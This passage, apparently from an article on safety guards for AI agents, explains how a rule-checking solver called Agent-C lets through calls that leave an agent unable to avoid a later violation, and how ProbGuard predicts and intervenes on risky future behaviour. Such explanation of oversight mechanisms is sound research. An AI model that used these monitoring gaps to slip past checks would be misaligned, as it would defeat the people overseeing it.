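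Finally, the solver looks for any continuation that the rules permit, whether or not the tools or other people would allow it. If an agent tries to open a file that it has no permission to close, Agent-C lets the call through because the rules still permit a continuation. Like the robot on the ledge, the agent then hasn't committed a violation but can't be sure of preventing one. Detecting this requires a model of what happens next. ProbGuard, another system Xiao and colleagues describe, learns such a model of the agent's behavior and intervenes when the estimated risk of a future violation passes a threshold. Its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are.
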